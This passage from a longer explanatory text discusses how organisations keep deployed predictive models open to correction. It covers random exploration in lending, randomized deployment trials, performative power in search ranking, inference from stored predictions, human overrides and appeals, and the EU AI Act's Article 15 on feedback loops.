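| The model's text mixed with human text | The human part | The rest |

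Every click gives a recommender some outside information, because people can ignore what they dislike, so it is unlikely to collapse as completely as a language model trained only on its own output. But a recommender can learn about an item only by showing it, whereas language-model developers can add human text on any subject without deploying anything, provided the text exists and they can tell that people wrote it.

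The hopeful results about language models assume that fresh human text is the same as it would have been without the models. Taori and Hashimoto draw all their new human examples from the original distribution, and Hardt's stable signal never changes. If people start to borrow phrases and mistakes from the models they use, fresh human text will contain some of the models' influence. A filter for machine-written text would not remove that influence, because people wrote the words.

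## How can a deployed model be kept open to correction?

To keep a deployed model open to correction, an organisation has to collect evidence that it would never get by following the model, and somebody has to be able to act on that evidence. A recommender gets no clicks on items it has stopped showing, and a lender gets no repayment records from applicants it refuses. Monitoring a model's accuracy won't fill these gaps, and a harmful model can even look more accurate after deployment than before.

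### Lending to people the model would refuse

Random exploration means acting against a model's advice in some randomly chosen cases, to see outcomes that following the advice would have hidden. For example, if a bank's model refuses 4,000 loan applicants, the bank could lend to a random 2% of them (80 people) anyway.

| Model's advice | Applicants | Loans | Defaults | Applicants each borrower represents | Estimated defaults if all had loans |
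|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 6,000 | 6,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Refuse | 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

Each borrower's weight is one divided by their chance of getting a loan, so a refused applicant with a 2% chance counts as 50 people. Using these weights, the bank estimates that 1,300 of the 10,000 applicants, or 13%, would default if they all had loans. Without the weights, it would see 320 defaults on 6,080 loans and estimate 5.3%. The method works because the bank chose the 80 refused applicants at random, so on average they resemble the other 3,920 even in ways it never recorded. But 80 is a small sample, so the estimated default rate of 25% among refused applicants has a 95% range from about 16% to 35%.

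Suppose the bank earns $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $600 on each default. The 80 extra loans bring in $6,000 and lose $12,000, so the experiment costs $6,000, or 1.5% of the $390,000 that the bank makes on its ordinary loans. In return, the bank may discover people it should have accepted. It breaks even on a group if one in seven defaults. If 20 of the 80 had short credit histories and only two of them defaulted, the model may be wrong about such people. But two defaults in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 32%, so the bank would need around 300 loans like these to be reasonably sure.

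The bank could learn more cheaply by accepting 10% of the applicants just below its cut-off and 0.5% of the riskiest, then weighting their results by 10 and 200 respectively. The estimates for the riskiest group would be very noisy, since one default would count as 200. Weighting can't correct for a group that has no chance of a loan, just as it can't for a district that gets no patrols.

Researchers seldom see data from a real experiment of this kind. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the applicants it accepted normally. The random sample includes people Monedo would have accepted anyway. The company had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which would imply that roughly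 73% to 84% of those it refused would have fallen behind, so its refusals were usually right.

Monedo would still have misjudged its models if it had tested them only on accepted applicants. Estimates of AUC made this way were typically off by about 0.12. Weighting the accepted applicants to look more like the whole population didn't help, because the data still contained no refused applicants' outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.01 by giving refused applicants provisional outcomes, drawn from their estimated chances of default. This method doesn't require lending to refused applicants, but they needed the random loans to show that it worked.

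### When is it wrong to randomise?

Exploration also harms some borrowers. In the invented bank, 20 people default on loans made against the model's recommendation, and at Monedo about three quarters of such loans would probably have ended in default. The case for exploration is strongest when the loan is small, the applicant is close to the cut-off and knows about the experiment, and the bank absorbs the loss. Refusing good applicants at random is harder to defend, because they lose a loan and get nothing in return.

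Some experiments would be plainly unethical. A hospital could learn how asthma patients with pneumonia fare without intensive care by withholding it from a few, but doctors already have good reason to think some would die. Randomising is easier to justify when experts don't know which option is better, or when there isn't enough of something for everyone.

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial of the latter kind. A mental health centre had a model that predicted people's risk of bad outcomes, but could offer extra outreach to only some of them. The researchers randomly divided people into a group eligible for the extra outreach and a group that got only the existing services. From the eligible group, they chose people at every level of predicted risk, not only the highest. This lets them test the model's predictions and learn which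 people outreach helps most, who may not be those at greatest risk.

### Trials of deployment

Exploration tests individual decisions, while a trial of deployment tests the whole decision-making process by comparing results for people or sites with and without the model.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They can investigate only about 30%. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being taken into foster care within two years. For 17 months, a random draw determined whether the team could see a household's scores, and the household kept its status if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

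The researchers measured success with hospital records from the whole state. Hospital staff record a broken arm whether or not the agency investigated the family. Entry into foster care would have been a poor measure, since the agency influences it and a higher score might itself lead to more removals.

Children's later admissions for injuries fell by 21% where teams could see the scores. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't. The teams carried out about as many investigations as before, but chose them better. They also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm, although only 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

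This is good evidence that the tool helped, but it isn't conclusive. The 95% range for the index runs from almost no effect to twice the estimate. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. Several of the individual outcomes were statistically significant only among children referred in the first year. The trial also can't show what would happen if later versions of the model were trained on decisions that this one influenced.

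Engineers update models often, and a new trial for every version would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows what an old trial can reveal about a new model. Suppose that in a trial, some hospitals got a warning when a patient's predicted risk of sepsis was above 50%, and others got no warnings. The hospitals now want to warn only above 70%. The trial included patients above 70% who had warnings and patients below 70% who didn't, so it can give a minimum estimate of how well the new rule would work. This assumes that staff respond at least as well to the new warnings, which is plausible if fewer of them are false alarms.

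Lowering the cut-off to 30% is different, because no patient between 30% and 50% ever had a warning. If a tenth of all patients fall in that range, the trial alone leaves the overall survival rate uncertain by up to 10 percentage points. The hospital could remove this uncertainty by issuing warnings at random, but staff would then stop trusting the warnings, as Chen and Oberst point out. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in the original trial instead. They also give a simulated case where a more accurate update leads to worse outcomes, so better accuracy isn't enough reason to skip the check.

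### How far can a platform move people?

An organisation that knows how strongly its model influences people can judge how far to trust the data it collects. Performative power measures this influence:

performative power = the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm

The average uses the size of each person's change, so increases and decreases don't cancel. If people always clicked on the search result they wanted, wherever it appeared, reordering the results would give a search engine no performative power over their clicks.

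Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this for online search in *An engine not a camera*. (The title alludes to MacKenzie's book about option pricing.) Their browser extension randomly assigned each new search either the normal order of results or one of several alternatives, and kept that order if the person repeated the search. It rearranged the results before the page appeared, which added about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. It recorded which position people clicked but not what they had searched for. Over five months, 85 participants supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

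In the normal order, people clicked the first result 43% of the time. When the extension swapped it with the second, they clicked it 24% of the time, so it lost 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, ads, the box and a one-place drop together cut the first result's clicks by 66% from what they would have been without all three.

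The extension tested only a few of the changes Google could make, so the measured effects give a minimum for Google's performative power. The figure for a one-place change in position is 0.19 on a 0-to-1 scale. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, not a random sample, though European competition investigators had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK. The method also assumes that changing one search doesn't affect a person's behaviour in the next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also require that participants in such experiments don't affect one another. An experiment on separate searches would miss slower effects, such as websites closing because they had lost their visitors.

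Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine had ranked by clicks, its own data would therefore have confirmed any of these orders, so all of them were close to performatively stable. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. So Google's ranking contained information about what people wanted, though clicks alone would have exaggerated it.

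The experiment needed no help from Google, so a regulator could run something similar. It was designed with a real case in mind, the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. Measuring a platform's influence can show how much it is able to redirect people, but can't settle whether it should.

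### Learning from old predictions

An organisation may already have evidence about its model's influence if it has kept the model's past predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes fitting a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's details and the prediction they received. The organisation could then estimate what would happen if it deployed a different model.

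Old predictions often can't separate the two influences, though. Suppose x measures an applicant's debts, and the bank predicts a default rate of 0.5x. A higher prediction raises the interest rate, so the true relationship is:

default rate = 0.3x + 0.4 × predicted default rate

With this model in use, the default rate is 0.3x + 0.2x = 0.5x. The records would look the same if debts alone caused a default rate of 0.5x and predictions had no effect. The difference matters when the bank considers a new model that predicts 0.25x. For an applicant with x = 0.4, switching to the new model would lower the default rate from 20% to 16%, but if predictions had no effect, it would stay at 20%.

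Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that old predictions can be enough to measure how predictions affect outcomes in three situations. One is when the predictions contain some randomness, perhaps because the bank added noise to protect privacy. Suppose that, among people with x = 0.4, some received a prediction of 15% and others 25%. Their default rates would be 18% and 22%. The 10-point difference in predictions caused a 4-point difference in defaults, so raising the prediction by one point raises the default rate by 0.4 points.

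The old model may also be more complicated than the direct effect of a person's details. If its predictions follow a curve but debts directly affect defaults in a straight line, any curve in the default rates must come from the predictions. This inference works only if the analyst knows that the direct effect is a straight line. If it is curved, the analyst will mistake that curve for an effect of the predictions.

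In the remaining case, the model sorts people into categories, such as high and low risk. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but get different labels, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off shows the label's effect. Applying that estimate to people far from the cut-off requires assuming that the label affects everyone equally.

The researchers tested the method on census records to which they had added invented effects of predictions. In each of the three situations, including the old predictions helped the second model forecast the effects of a new model. When none of the three applied, including them made its forecasts worse. The theory also assumes that predictions don't change who applies or what is recorded about them. Even so, storing predictions costs little, and an organisation that deletes them can't use them to make these estimates later. Mendler-Dünner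 and colleagues advise using such estimates for small changes to a model, since estimates for larger changes depend more on the assumptions.

### Who can contradict the model?

People can also correct a model by rejecting its advice, which works best when they have information that the model doesn't use. In the Colorado trial, the score summarised a family's history but did not include the current allegation. A child with no history might have a low score even if somebody had just reported sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate.

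The social workers noted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it, but didn't follow it mechanically. Seeing the scores didn't lead them to investigate more high-scoring children overall. Their notes suggest that having the score left them more time to consider what had changed in a family. The county couldn't legally let the score decide alone, so the trial had no group where it did. Grimon and Mills instead used the data to estimate how the tool would have done alone, and concluded that the workers with the tool probably did better.

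They also cite several studies in which people overrode algorithms when they shouldn't have. The Colorado workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had information the model didn't use, they had practised on examples where the score should not decide the case, they discussed each case in a group, and nobody penalised them for ignoring the score. Uber's operator was alone in a car that nearly always drove itself, and had only one comparable advantage, a view of the road.

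Letting staff override the model doesn't replace random exploration. If bank staff approve a few applicants the model refused because they seem reliable, and only 5% default, the other refused applicants wouldn't necessarily default at the same rate. The staff's reasons for choosing those few may not be in the records, and without them the bank can't calculate the weights needed to correct for the selection.

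An appeal lets the person affected contradict the model. Evidence about who manages to appeal is harder to find, but people can't appeal a decision they don't know about. In Colorado, families the agency chose not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. People also need evidence to support their case, and many Robodebt recipients had thrown theirs away.

Appeals can mislead an organisation about its error rate, because few people appeal and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of those 1,000 appeal, and 1% of the other 9,000, the bank will receive 140 appeals. A perfect reviewer would uphold 50 of them, or 36%, although the true error rate is 10%, and 950 mistakes would remain. If the people who appeal are mostly those with time and good records, the corrections will mostly help people like them.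 Reviewing a random 200 refusals would give a fairer estimate, provided reviewers could tell which were mistakes. A successful appeal should also prompt a search for similar cases, which Robodebt's officials failed to do.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act will require developers to address feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 says that high-risk systems must be accurate and robust, and its fourth paragraph requires developers of these learning systems to remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and to take appropriate measures against any such loops (European Commission, *Article 15*).

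Article 15 doesn't specify which measures are appropriate. A lender could presumably use random exploration or keep records of past predictions, but the article requires neither. Two phrases may also narrow the duty. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it once a year and releases a new version. And the radiotherapy model that harmed patients would have looked accurate after retraining, so a developer might argue that its outputs weren't biased. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15.

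The duty does not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Developers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so the unfinished standards may settle much of what Article 15 leaves open.

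Many older systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. The rules will cover a high-risk system already in use when they start to apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.
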